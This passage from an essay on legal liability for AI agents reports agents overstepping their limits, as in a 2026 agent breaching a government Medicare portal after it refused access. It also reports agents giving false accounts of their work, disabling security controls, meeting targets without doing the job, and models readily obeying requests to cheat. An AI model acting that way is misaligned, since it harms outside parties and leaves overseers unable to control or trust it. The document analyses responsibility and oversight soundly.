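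OpenAI has a better defence if nobody could have foreseen the intrusion. Commentators have called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, so the company had no public precedent in June. But Dana McKay of RMIT University in Melbourne argues that the word "misaligned" is "a bit disingenuous", because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. If she is right, OpenAI could have anticipated that an agent might keep trying after a website refused it, even if the company could not have predicted which portal would be involved.

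Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said OpenAI could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. That would have been safe, but the agent's task was internet research. OpenAI could have given the agent saved copies of public web pages, though the test would have been less realistic. If OpenAI needed a live test, it also needed a person or a reliable alarm to monitor the agent.

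The Australian government is considering an offence that would not require proof of intent. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a developer would commit it if its model caused harm that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A careful developer could still avoid conviction, much as a careful trustee avoids paying for an agent's mistakes. Albanese did not directly say whether the June breach would have been an offence under the proposed laws.

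### Anthropic, Meta and the testing partner

Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Citing the misconfiguration is more useful than saying that a model did something unintended, because it identifies a mistake by the people who set up the tests. Anthropic was also admitting a lapse in the selection duty, which includes setting the terms on which an agent works.

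At least three months passed between the earliest of these evaluations and Anthropic's report. How much of that delay was a failure to report depends on when the company found out. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that it would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" after detecting such activity. That is a good promise, but it only takes effect once Anthropic has detected something. Orr also said that Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government systems.

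Meta attributed a similar event to a misconfiguration by its testing partner. If that is accurate, the partner should answer for the mistake, but Meta may have to answer too. On Goodin's account, a developer that delegates testing must still see to it that the testing is safe.

The developer may owe less under the law. Companies are usually vicariously liable for the negligence of their employees, but not for that of independent contractors. In the swimming-lesson case, the court made an exception for a child in the council's care. A stranger whose server an agent enters has no such relationship with the developer, so a court might not extend the exception to them. The stranger would then have to show that the developer itself was careless, for example in choosing the tester, or sue the tester, which may have much less money.

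A developer decides how capable a model to give a contractor for testing and which safeguards to remove. It can also make the test safer by inspecting the test environment beforehand, insisting on receiving the logs, keeping the power to cut off access, and requiring the contractor to report within a day any contact with an outside system. If Meta did all this and the partner later changed a setting, it would be unfair to call Meta irresponsible, even though the testing was unsafe. If Meta sent a powerful model to a firm whose set-up it had never examined, the partner's misconfiguration was Meta's failure too.

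In either case, the developer should be the one to make sure the victim hears about the breach. Someone who finds an intruder's traces can't be expected to know which companies had a contract with each other, and a small testing firm may fear losing its biggest client if it speaks up.

### Would liability make developers keep quiet?

Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed. Punishing developers for breaches they report could therefore discourage them from disclosing others.

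If a breach carried a penalty of $10 million and outsiders had a 10 per cent chance of discovering it on their own, a developer that reported it would pay $10 million, while one that kept quiet would pay $1 million on average. Halving the penalty for prompt reporters would still leave them paying $5 million. If hiding a breach also added $50 million to the penalty, keeping quiet would cost $6 million on average, and reporting promptly for $5 million would be cheaper.

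Developers have motives besides avoiding penalties. OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach although it apparently had no legal duty to, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome mandatory reporting. But a smaller company that gets less public attention might choose not to report a breach.

The review that Albanese commissioned after the breach recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the acceptance did not create a reporting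 duty or set a start date.

It is reasonable to lower the fine for developers who report a breach promptly, because they may have information that nobody else has. But if a report also ended the victims' claims for compensation, a developer could avoid paying for the harm by reporting it quickly. Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to face criminal liability because fines hardly hurt such wealthy firms. That might make them more careful, but it would also give them a personal reason to hide a breach, so employees who disclose one would need protection too.

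A deadline that runs from discovery also gives developers a reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI has said it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records for incidents like this one. A developer that never searched would save that money and never have anything to report. A reporting law would therefore need to require developers to search as well, or count the deadline from when a reasonable check would have found the breach.

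## Experiments and studies on people who delegate to machines

Lawsuits and incidents show what delegators say after something has gone wrong. Experiments provide good evidence that people cheat more when they can leave the cheating to a machine, at least for small sums, but much less evidence that others then treat them more leniently.

### Lying about a die roll

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

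The researchers randomly divided 597 Americans into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it differently.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
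| A program learning from examples | Chose a set of example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, participants could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty was much the same as in the table.

The researchers' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out how to get it. Vagueness can't explain everything, because honesty also fell from 95 to 75 per cent when people had to spell out the rules. The researchers had not expected that fall.

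The figure for the dial may also exaggerate how many people meant to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and only people who turned it all the way to accuracy counted as honest. Some who chose a middle setting may not have thought of it as lying. Vague instructions are a problem partly because a person who wants a lie and a person who hasn't thought about it can give the same instruction.

### Instructions that leave room for lying

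An operator who sets vague terms for an agent can breach the selection duty. Suppose a gym owner has an agent answer members who want to cancel, and tells it only to keep as many of them as possible. The agent starts falsely telling members that cancelling costs £200. The owner never told it to lie, but she was responsible for dealing honestly with her members, and nothing in her instructions gave her reason to believe that the agent would.

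She could have made her instructions much better, with almost no effort, by adding one sentence forbidding false statements about fees, the kind of limit that Baum and colleagues recommend. She doesn't have to replace the goal with a long list of rules.

People can also get dishonest results by choosing a dishonest agent. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants see agents' past die-roll reports before choosing one. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar preference in an earlier experiment, where people tended to pick the human agents who would donate least.

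This complicates the defence "I chose and watched it with care". The gym owner could test five agents, keep the records, and appear to have selected carefully, while using the test to find the agent that misleads members most effectively. A court that sees her test results should ask what she was testing for.

### Agents that do as they are told

Most people instruct today's agents in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules. Requests to cheat were not significantly more common in the instructions for the chatbot than in those for the human.

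The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to AI models. They also ran a version in which participants reported earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across both versions, human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 95 per cent of such requests in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

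Employees can refuse instructions, which gives their employer a safeguard that the employer never had to set up. If the gym owner asked her receptionist to invent a cancellation fee, he might object or warn the members. An operator who replaces staff with agents loses some of this protection and has to find a substitute.

The researchers tried adding messages to the models' instructions to discourage cheating. The most effective message said that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances" and came at the end of the user's own text. General reminders about honesty reduced cheating much less, and three of the four models still usually cheated in the die-roll task. A user who wants the agent to cheat will not add the ban, so the employer or the developer has to foresee the particular lie and add a ban against it.

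All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may refuse more often. But the oldest, GPT-4, responded best to the messages, so newer models are not necessarily harder to misuse.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to a machine can make people behave better in a game where a group risks a loss unless its members contribute enough. All members gain if the group succeeds, whereas lying about a die roll benefits only the liar.

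### Do people punish delegators less for using a machine?

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this in 2019 with 149 people at a German university. The experiment had four steps:

1. Everyone had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles.
2. Each participant decided whether to rely on their own answers or a delegate's. For 76 participants the delegate was another participant. For the other 73 it was an algorithm, which the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.
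3. The experimenters picked one of the chosen answers at random. If it was right, a third participant earned a bonus.
4. That third participant could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away. They had to state an amount for each possible case, without knowing which had occurred.

The table shows the average amounts that participants added after a wrong answer.

| Available delegate | Decision-maker relied on own answers | Decision-maker delegated | Difference |
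|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | €0.73 | €0.83 | €0.10 |
| Algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 | €0.44 |

The difference was statistically significant for the algorithm (*p* = 0.041) but not for the human delegate (*p* = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. All the averages are positive, though, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward for failure.

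The evidence is also too weak to establish the paper's conclusion that a machine protects a delegator better than a person does, though it is a reason to investigate further. Each test compares delegating with doing one's own work, and the paper reports no direct test of the algorithm against the human delegate. The advantage of delegating was about 35 cents larger with the algorithm. The reported *p*-values imply that a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in five if the kind of delegate made no difference.

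If people really are more lenient toward someone who delegates to an algorithm, that leniency is hard to justify in this case. The algorithm was no more reliable than the human delegates, so choosing it was no more careful.

The participants did not seem to expect any leniency. In the algorithm group, 56 per cent delegated, against 46 per cent in the other group, but the difference was not significant. Participants were more likely to delegate if they doubted their own answers. Feier and colleagues warn that others may exploit the leniency once more people know about it.

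Some other experiments they cite found that people put less blame on a human who monitors an AI than on one who works without AI. But another, by Strobel and Kirchkamp, found no significant difference in how responsible or guilty people felt when they shared a decision with a machine instead of a person.

### How users check their agents

Most people who use agents want them to do what they were asked, and aren't trying to cheat anyone. *Babysitting AI Agents* examined how agents let these users down, drawing on 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model to help, the study found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups. It excluded cases where an agent wasn't capable of the task.

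| What the agent did | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early, ran on or wasted resources | 29.0% | Called a language model 50 times for a job that a simple lookup could do |
| Ignored instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% | Got its plan approved, then did something else |
| Gave a false account | 17.3% | Reported an update to 15 files but had missed one |
| Misjudged its authority | 15.7% | Rewrote a text when the user wanted only advice |
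| Flattered the user or sounded too certain | 6.8% | Gave wrong answers confidently |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | Gave out customers' names and reservation times |
| Met a target without doing the job | 1.9% | Marked support requests as resolved before customers had confirmed it |

These shares show what people complain about online, not how often agents fail. About three-quarters of the posts describing failures came from three forums about coding tools.

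The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, most of them software engineers or researchers. Each read short descriptions of five kinds of failure and rated how serious and how easy to notice they were. The failures they considered most serious, such as an agent switching off a security control, were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice. Only one of the 14 people who rated the exposure of information had experienced it, though it may have happened to others without their knowing.

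The users supervised their agents mainly by rewriting the instructions, restricting what the agent could do without asking, and checking its work themselves. Rewriting was the most common remedy, at 36 per cent of those proposed. Users favoured checking by hand when an agent had given a false account, because they could not then rely on its summary.

One participant found that an agent had gone beyond its task, so they discarded all its changes and made the correction themselves. They now read every change before accepting it. Yet they called the failure only slightly serious and said they would probably delegate again.

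This suggests that some users treat checking and redoing work as a normal part of using an agent. The survey did not measure how long this takes. One Reddit user complained of having to "babysit" most of an agent's actions, which took several times longer than doing the job alone, but frustrated people are more likely to post. The survey may be biased the other way, because it recruited frequent users of agents and would have missed anyone who gave up because of the checking.

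The ratings are only expectations, but they matter for the claim that "the human supervisor should have caught it". Coding agent suppliers' terms of service make users responsible for the output. It is fair to blame a user for missing an obvious error, such as a confident answer that a quick search would disprove, but less fair to blame her for missing a disabled security control if the supplier's software never showed her what the agent had done.

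### People who never chose the agent

A person affected by someone else's agent may be unable to read its records or change its instructions, as its user can. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined what 63 public documents about AI agents revealed about controls. The sample comprised 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents detailed enough to analyse, so the sample does not represent agents in general.

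| What the document clearly described | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Records of what it does | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause for review before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect people other than their users, but few of them described a way to notify those people or let them object. Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about designing AI in general, not about a working agent.

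Suppose an office manager's agent mistakenly cancels a colleague's flight while tidying up the company's travel bookings. The log records every step, but it doesn't help the colleague, who finds out at the airport and doesn't know an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier that affected people could use to find out who is responsible and ask for a correction. The company would still have to tell the colleague about the cancellation, preferably while he could still rebook. Setting limits in advance might also have helped, such as requiring the agent to ask before cancelling anyone else's trip.

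The counts cover only what the documents make public. A paper about how well an agent books flights has little reason to describe the airline's complaints department, even if the airline has a good one. The 17 other documents had the same gap. Of these, 11 clearly described the agent's tools, but only one clearly described a way to challenge the agent. Companies may explain how to complain in documents outside the sample. One researcher classified all 63 documents, so nobody knows whether a second would have classified them the same way.

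### From small bets to firms and courts

The experiments support one version of "the AI did it" quite well, in that people who would not lie themselves may give a machine a goal that leads it to lie for them. They can do this before anyone has been harmed or has complained. It is harder to say whether firms do the same, because a participant in the die-roll study could gain at most 25 cents by lying and faced no penalty, whereas a firm may gain millions and face a lawsuit.

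Firms also divide up the work. A director sets a target for keeping customers, a manager passes it on, and an employee types it into an agent. Each can say they only passed on a legitimate goal. No participant in these experiments worked in such a chain, so the experiments may understate how easily people in a company can avoid asking for a lie.

Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Nobody may be able to prove what a gym owner hinted to her receptionist, but a member's lawyer may be able to obtain a log of her instructions to an AI agent.

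Courts also judge differently from the participants in the puzzle experiment, who could not ask a delegator for reasons. A judge or jury can hear what the operator knew, what it tested and what it could have prevented. The tribunal in Air Canada's case and the jury in Tesla's both held the company responsible despite its attempts to shift responsibility.

But someone pursued each of these disputes. If people are more forgiving when a machine makes a mistake, the effect may be greatest among customers who excuse the error as the computer's and never complain. Courts cannot correct that leniency because those cases never reach them.

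## Proposals to give AI agents legal duties of their own

AI agents have no legal duties in the United States, and nobody can sue them. Albania's Constitutional Court likewise said that Diella had no legal personality. Two recent proposals would give agents legal duties. A third would leave them without duties but use their conduct as evidence against the people behind them. Giving agents duties might make it easier to hold their operators liable, or it might let the operators blame the agents instead.

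### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want the law to treat capable AI agents as *legal actors*. The law would recognise an agent's actions as its own and impose duties on it, but would not have to give it the rights of a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues see no contradiction in an agent having duties without rights, since children already have rights with fewer duties than adults. They acknowledge that the historical precedent is slavery, which they reject as a model. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical study of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks to Spanish law for a better comparison.

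O'Keefe and colleagues argue that imposing a duty on a tool can be reasonable, though it may seem odd. If a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. AI agents can already read laws and follow them to some extent. If the law gave them no duties, a firm could replace a bookkeeper who must refuse to falsify accounts with an agent that has no such duty.

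Many legal duties depend on intent, which an AI may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer an equivalent of intent from an agent's plans and behaviour. In the Medicare case, a court could ask whether OpenAI's agent had planned to get past the website's refusals. If it had, the agent would have breached a duty, and the court could then ask what OpenAI had done to build an agent that obeys the law.

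Developers and operators would have to ensure that their agents follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues write that a legislature could enforce this duty by requiring developers to take reasonable care, making suppliers strictly liable for agents that are not law-following, or punishing people who knowingly use such agents. For high-stakes government work, where immunity often blocks lawsuits, they want agents to pass a test before anyone uses them. They are unsure how much advance testing to require of private firms.

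These rules mostly concern agents that nobody designed to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should be liable when a properly designed agent breaks the law anyway, which is when a careful operator and an injured stranger most need an answer. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the proposal's open questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without claiming that they agreed.

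Idaho and Utah have laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Those laws might still allow an agent to have duties but no rights, depending on how a person is defined. O'Keefe and colleagues say a legal person has both rights and duties. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, define personhood as the capacity to hold rights or duties, so by their definition an agent with only duties would be a person.

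### An agent that nobody owns

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose giving legal rights and responsibilities to AI agents that have no owner a victim could sue. One example is a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They expect such cases to become common, partly because living owners can also hide behind anonymous companies. The law could choose which rights and responsibilities to give an agent without first settling whether it is conscious. For example, it could let the agent make contracts and subject it to penalties without letting it vote.

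One proposal is to treat AI agents like ships. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship that has caused damage and sell it to pay the victim, even if the owner is abroad and never appears. Similarly, an agent could be required to register before doing business, and a court could seize its money or cancel its registration. Suppliers of the underlying AI models could refuse to run unregistered agents.

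But a ship is valuable and cannot copy itself. An agent that has lost its registration might return under a new identity, much as some companies close and reopen under another name to escape their debts. Losing a registration would then be little more than an inconvenience. To prevent this, Leibo and colleagues suggest identities that nobody can transfer and deposits that an agent forfeits if it breaks the rules.

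If an agent does have an owner, Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to do business with. The slave owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. The owner of an AI agent might have to register capital or buy insurance for the agent. Mukherjee and Chang mention an exception in Roman law that made a master liable for the full amount of any transaction he had directly ordered. Without that exception, a modern fund would let an operator order an agent to take a risk and be liable only for what was in the fund.

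Under this proposal, operators would have to provide the money, and those who could be found might also face claims. Model developers would check agents' credentials and keep records. Leibo and colleagues say little else about developers because they assume other rules already hold developers accountable.

The proposal makes most sense for abandoned agents, since a victim can at least collect whatever money the agent has. It is less persuasive for an agent with a known operator, because being able to sue the agent as well helps the victim only if the operator remains liable.

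### The agent's conduct as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang would give the agent no duties at all. They want courts to examine three features of the system for evidence of human fault:

- Its goals can show what its developer or operator intended.
- Its ability to predict outcomes can show what they should have foreseen.
- Its safeguards can show how much care they took.

In the main example, someone asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user didn't ask for this, and the agents cannot be defendants. A court could still examine what the developer had trained the agent to achieve. If the developer had rewarded the agent for getting around copyright protection, that would be evidence of intent. Telling a system to maximise user engagement "at all costs" might show recklessness or negligence instead.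 All liability would stay with the developer, operator and user, depending on what each had done.

This evidence could help plaintiffs under California's AB 316, which still lets defendants argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A company could hardly make that argument if its own agent had logged a warning about the risk.

However, the rule could encourage developers to log fewer warnings. Courts could discourage this by treating missing records as a failure of care. Mukherjee and Chang also count the knowledge in a model's training data as evidence of what its developer could have foreseen. Because models learn from so much text, this could make almost any harm foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang concede that courts still have to work out the limits. Better evidence of fault also doesn't help a victim when nobody was at fault.

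### An artificial person with no money

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that year that people would use artificial legal persons to protect themselves from liability. According to Mukherjee and Chang, the three warned of a "legal black hole" that would absorb human responsibilities but could not really be punished. The Commission did not adopt the idea, and Bryson still opposes it in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026).

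An AI agent with its own legal duties could run out of money to meet them, as the International Tin Council did, and a court could not send the agent to prison. A group of states created the Council as a separate legal body, and it borrowed money to trade in tin. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. The English courts refused to make the member states pay, because the creditors had dealt with the Council and not with the states behind it.

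The objection doesn't apply to Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, which creates no artificial person. It is also weaker against O'Keefe and colleagues, who say that an agent's duties do not excuse its developer or operator. An agent without rights could not own money, so nobody could plausibly tell a victim to collect from it. But the objection is serious for Leibo and colleagues' fund if victims can claim only from the fund.

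The best way to keep an agent's legal duties from shielding its operator from liability is to make the operator vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee. The agent's duties could help establish that liability. An employer normally pays because an employee has wronged someone, but software cannot legally wrong anyone unless the law gives it duties. If the agent had a duty to take care, a court could find that it had breached the duty and order the operator to pay.

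Legislators could also require a fund or insurance, although that protects victims only if it is large enough. Or courts could hold the people behind the agent liable, as they sometimes do when people misuse a company. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1991 study in which courts made the shareholders of closely held companies pay in about 40 per cent of cases. A victim could spend years in court before learning whether those people had to pay her, so it would be better to make the operator liable from the start.

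### Why a small fund leads to too little care

Suppose a food company lets an AI agent run a refrigeration plant that uses ammonia. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent will cause a leak by mistake, which would cost neighbouring businesses $1,000,000. An independent alarm that shuts the plant down would cost $20,000 a year and reduce the risk to 1 per cent.

The alarm is worth buying. Without it, the expected harm is 5 per cent of $1,000,000, or $50,000 a year. With it, the expected harm is $10,000. The company would spend $20,000 to prevent $40,000 of harm.

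Now suppose the law makes the agent the only defendant and requires the company to give it a fund of $100,000. The company's expected loss is $5,000 a year without the alarm and $1,000 with it. The alarm would cost $20,000 and save the company only $4,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If a leak happens, the neighbours also bear $900,000 of the loss.

The alarm reduces the risk by 4 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the company could lose more than $500,000. A fund of that size would give the company just enough reason to buy the alarm, but the neighbours would still bear half the loss. The size of the fund needed also depends on the precaution. If the alarm cost $30,000, it would still be worth buying, but the fund would have to hold more than $750,000.

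Even full liability works only if victims make claims. If there were a 50 per cent chance that the neighbours would pursue the company, the alarm would save the company $20,000 on average, which is what the alarm costs. The puzzle experiment suggested that people may be more lenient when someone has relied on a machine. If that leniency keeps victims from complaining, companies will have less reason to be careful.

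### Three rules for the operator

The table compares three rules, assuming that the company can pay, that the neighbours always sue and, for vicarious liability, that any leak counts as a wrong by the agent.

| Rule | Expected payments without the alarm | Expected payments with the alarm | Does the company buy it? | What the neighbours receive if a leak happens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | No | Nothing |
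| Liability only for careless selection or supervision | $50,000 | $0 | Yes | Nothing |
| Full vicarious liability | $50,000 | $10,000 | Yes | $1,000,000 |

Liability for carelessness gives the company the strongest reason to buy the alarm, because the alarm frees it from all liability. But this works only if a court would find it careless to run the plant without an alarm. If the company knows of a cheap change to the agent's settings that no outsider would think of, vicarious liability would give it a reason to make that change too.

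The rules also affect whether the company uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent saves it $25,000 a year compared with staff who would not cause leaks. Using the agent safely costs $30,000 ($20,000 for the alarm and $10,000 in remaining expected harm), so the company should keep its staff. With no liability, it would use the agent without an alarm and keep the whole $25,000. If it were liable only for carelessness, it would buy the alarm and still gain $5,000, while its neighbours would bear the remaining risk. Under vicarious liability, it would lose $5,000 by using the agent, so it would keep its staff.

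An employer normally has to pay for leaks that its staff cause through carelessness. Vicarious liability for AI agents would make a company pay for their careless leaks too, so it could compare staff and agents fairly. Otherwise it might replace careful people with a less careful agent only because the agent's mistakes cost it less.

There is still a reasonable case for limiting liability. Suppose the agent also cuts the plant's pollution, which is worth $15,000 a year to the neighbours. Its total benefit is now $40,000, more than the $30,000 it costs to use safely. Under full vicarious liability, the company would still reject the agent because the company gets only $25,000 of the benefit. A limit could make such delegation worthwhile for the company.

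Limits on liability also help people take risks that could otherwise ruin them. Many people would never invest in a company if they could lose their homes over its debts. A small firm may face the same problem when it uses an agent, especially if insurers know too little about the risk to offer full cover. Mukherjee and Chang describe a proposal to treat an AI as a company with limited liability and compulsory insurance. The AI's human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct.

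These are good reasons to consider some limit, but not one as low as $100,000 for an agent that can do $1,000,000 of damage. If legislators want the cleaner air, they can subsidise the agent or pay for a public compensation fund. It seems unfair to make the people near the leak bear the losses for everyone else's benefit.

Vicarious liability also has a gap. The company could move the agent into a subsidiary with only $100,000, which would have much the same effect as a small fund. O'Keefe and colleagues list arrangements like this among their reasons not to rely on lawsuits alone. Compulsory insurance would help, particularly if insurers charged less for plants with an alarm. If every company paid the same premium, the neighbours would be compensated, but the company would again have little reason to buy the alarm.

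For dangerous work like this, vicarious liability with compulsory insurance looks like the best of the three rules. It is harsher on someone like the freelance programmer whose coding agent deleted a client's records, because she may have to pay for the supplier's fault and recover almost nothing from the supplier. A legislature that makes operators vicariously liable should therefore also stop suppliers from using standard terms to avoid paying for their own faults.

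### When agents hire other agents

An agent can delegate part of its task to another agent, which can delegate again. Suppose a small publisher asks its agent to arrange a Spanish edition of an unpublished memoir. The agent hires a translation agent from another firm, which hires a cheaper agent to translate some of the chapters. The cheaper agent posts them on a public website, and the publisher loses a $50,000 deal. The chapters also reveal the medical history of one of the author's former colleagues.

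*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that liability should follow the contracts in such a chain. The publisher would claim from whoever agreed to provide the translation, and that party would claim from whoever it hired, so no agent could escape accountability by blaming a subcontractor. Agents would also deposit money before starting work. But if the translation agent had deposited $5,000, the publisher would have to recover the other $45,000 from the firm behind the agent, if there was one.

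Because the publisher can hardly inspect every agent in the chain, the translation agent would check the cheaper agent's work and send the publisher a signed report. The publisher would then need to find out only whether the translation agent was good at checking, perhaps from an outside certificate. This fits Goodin's account, under which the publisher doesn't have to watch every step as long as it has good reason to believe that some process is catching errors.

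Passing on instructions correctly gets harder as chains of agents grow. If each agent has a 98 per cent chance of correctly passing on an instruction such as "keep this confidential", the instruction has only about an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten handovers.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests *liability firebreaks* for long delegation chains. These are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. The translation agent would have had to do one or the other before sharing the manuscript. An agent's promise to accept liability is worth something only if a firm or an insurer will pay, so if nobody will, the agent should have to stop and ask.

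The paper defines delegation as including the transfer of responsibility and accountability, which seems to conflict with Goodin's view that the delegator stays responsible. But its rules for chains mostly make more people or agents accountable without releasing the earlier ones. The translation agent becomes accountable for the chapters and remains so after passing them on. Goodin wouldn't object, because he doesn't think shares of responsibility have to add up to one.

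A firebreak could conflict with his view, depending on what it does. If it only means that the translation firm will reimburse the publisher, it settles who pays in the end, and the publisher remains responsible. If it also prevents the author's former colleague from claiming against the publisher, it transfers responsibility without her agreement.

The colleague has no contract with anyone in the chain, so rules based on contracts don't help her. Vicarious liability might not help either, because the publisher could argue that the other firms' agents were independent contractors, which it usually doesn't cover. If that argument succeeded, an operator could reduce its liability by having its agent hire outside agents for the riskiest work.

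Legislators could prevent this by keeping the publisher liable for the whole chain, except for any part for which an identifiable, insured firm had accepted liability to outsiders. American trust law releases careful trustees on a similar basis. This rule for publishers would give them a good reason to forbid their agents to hire any agent not backed by such a firm.
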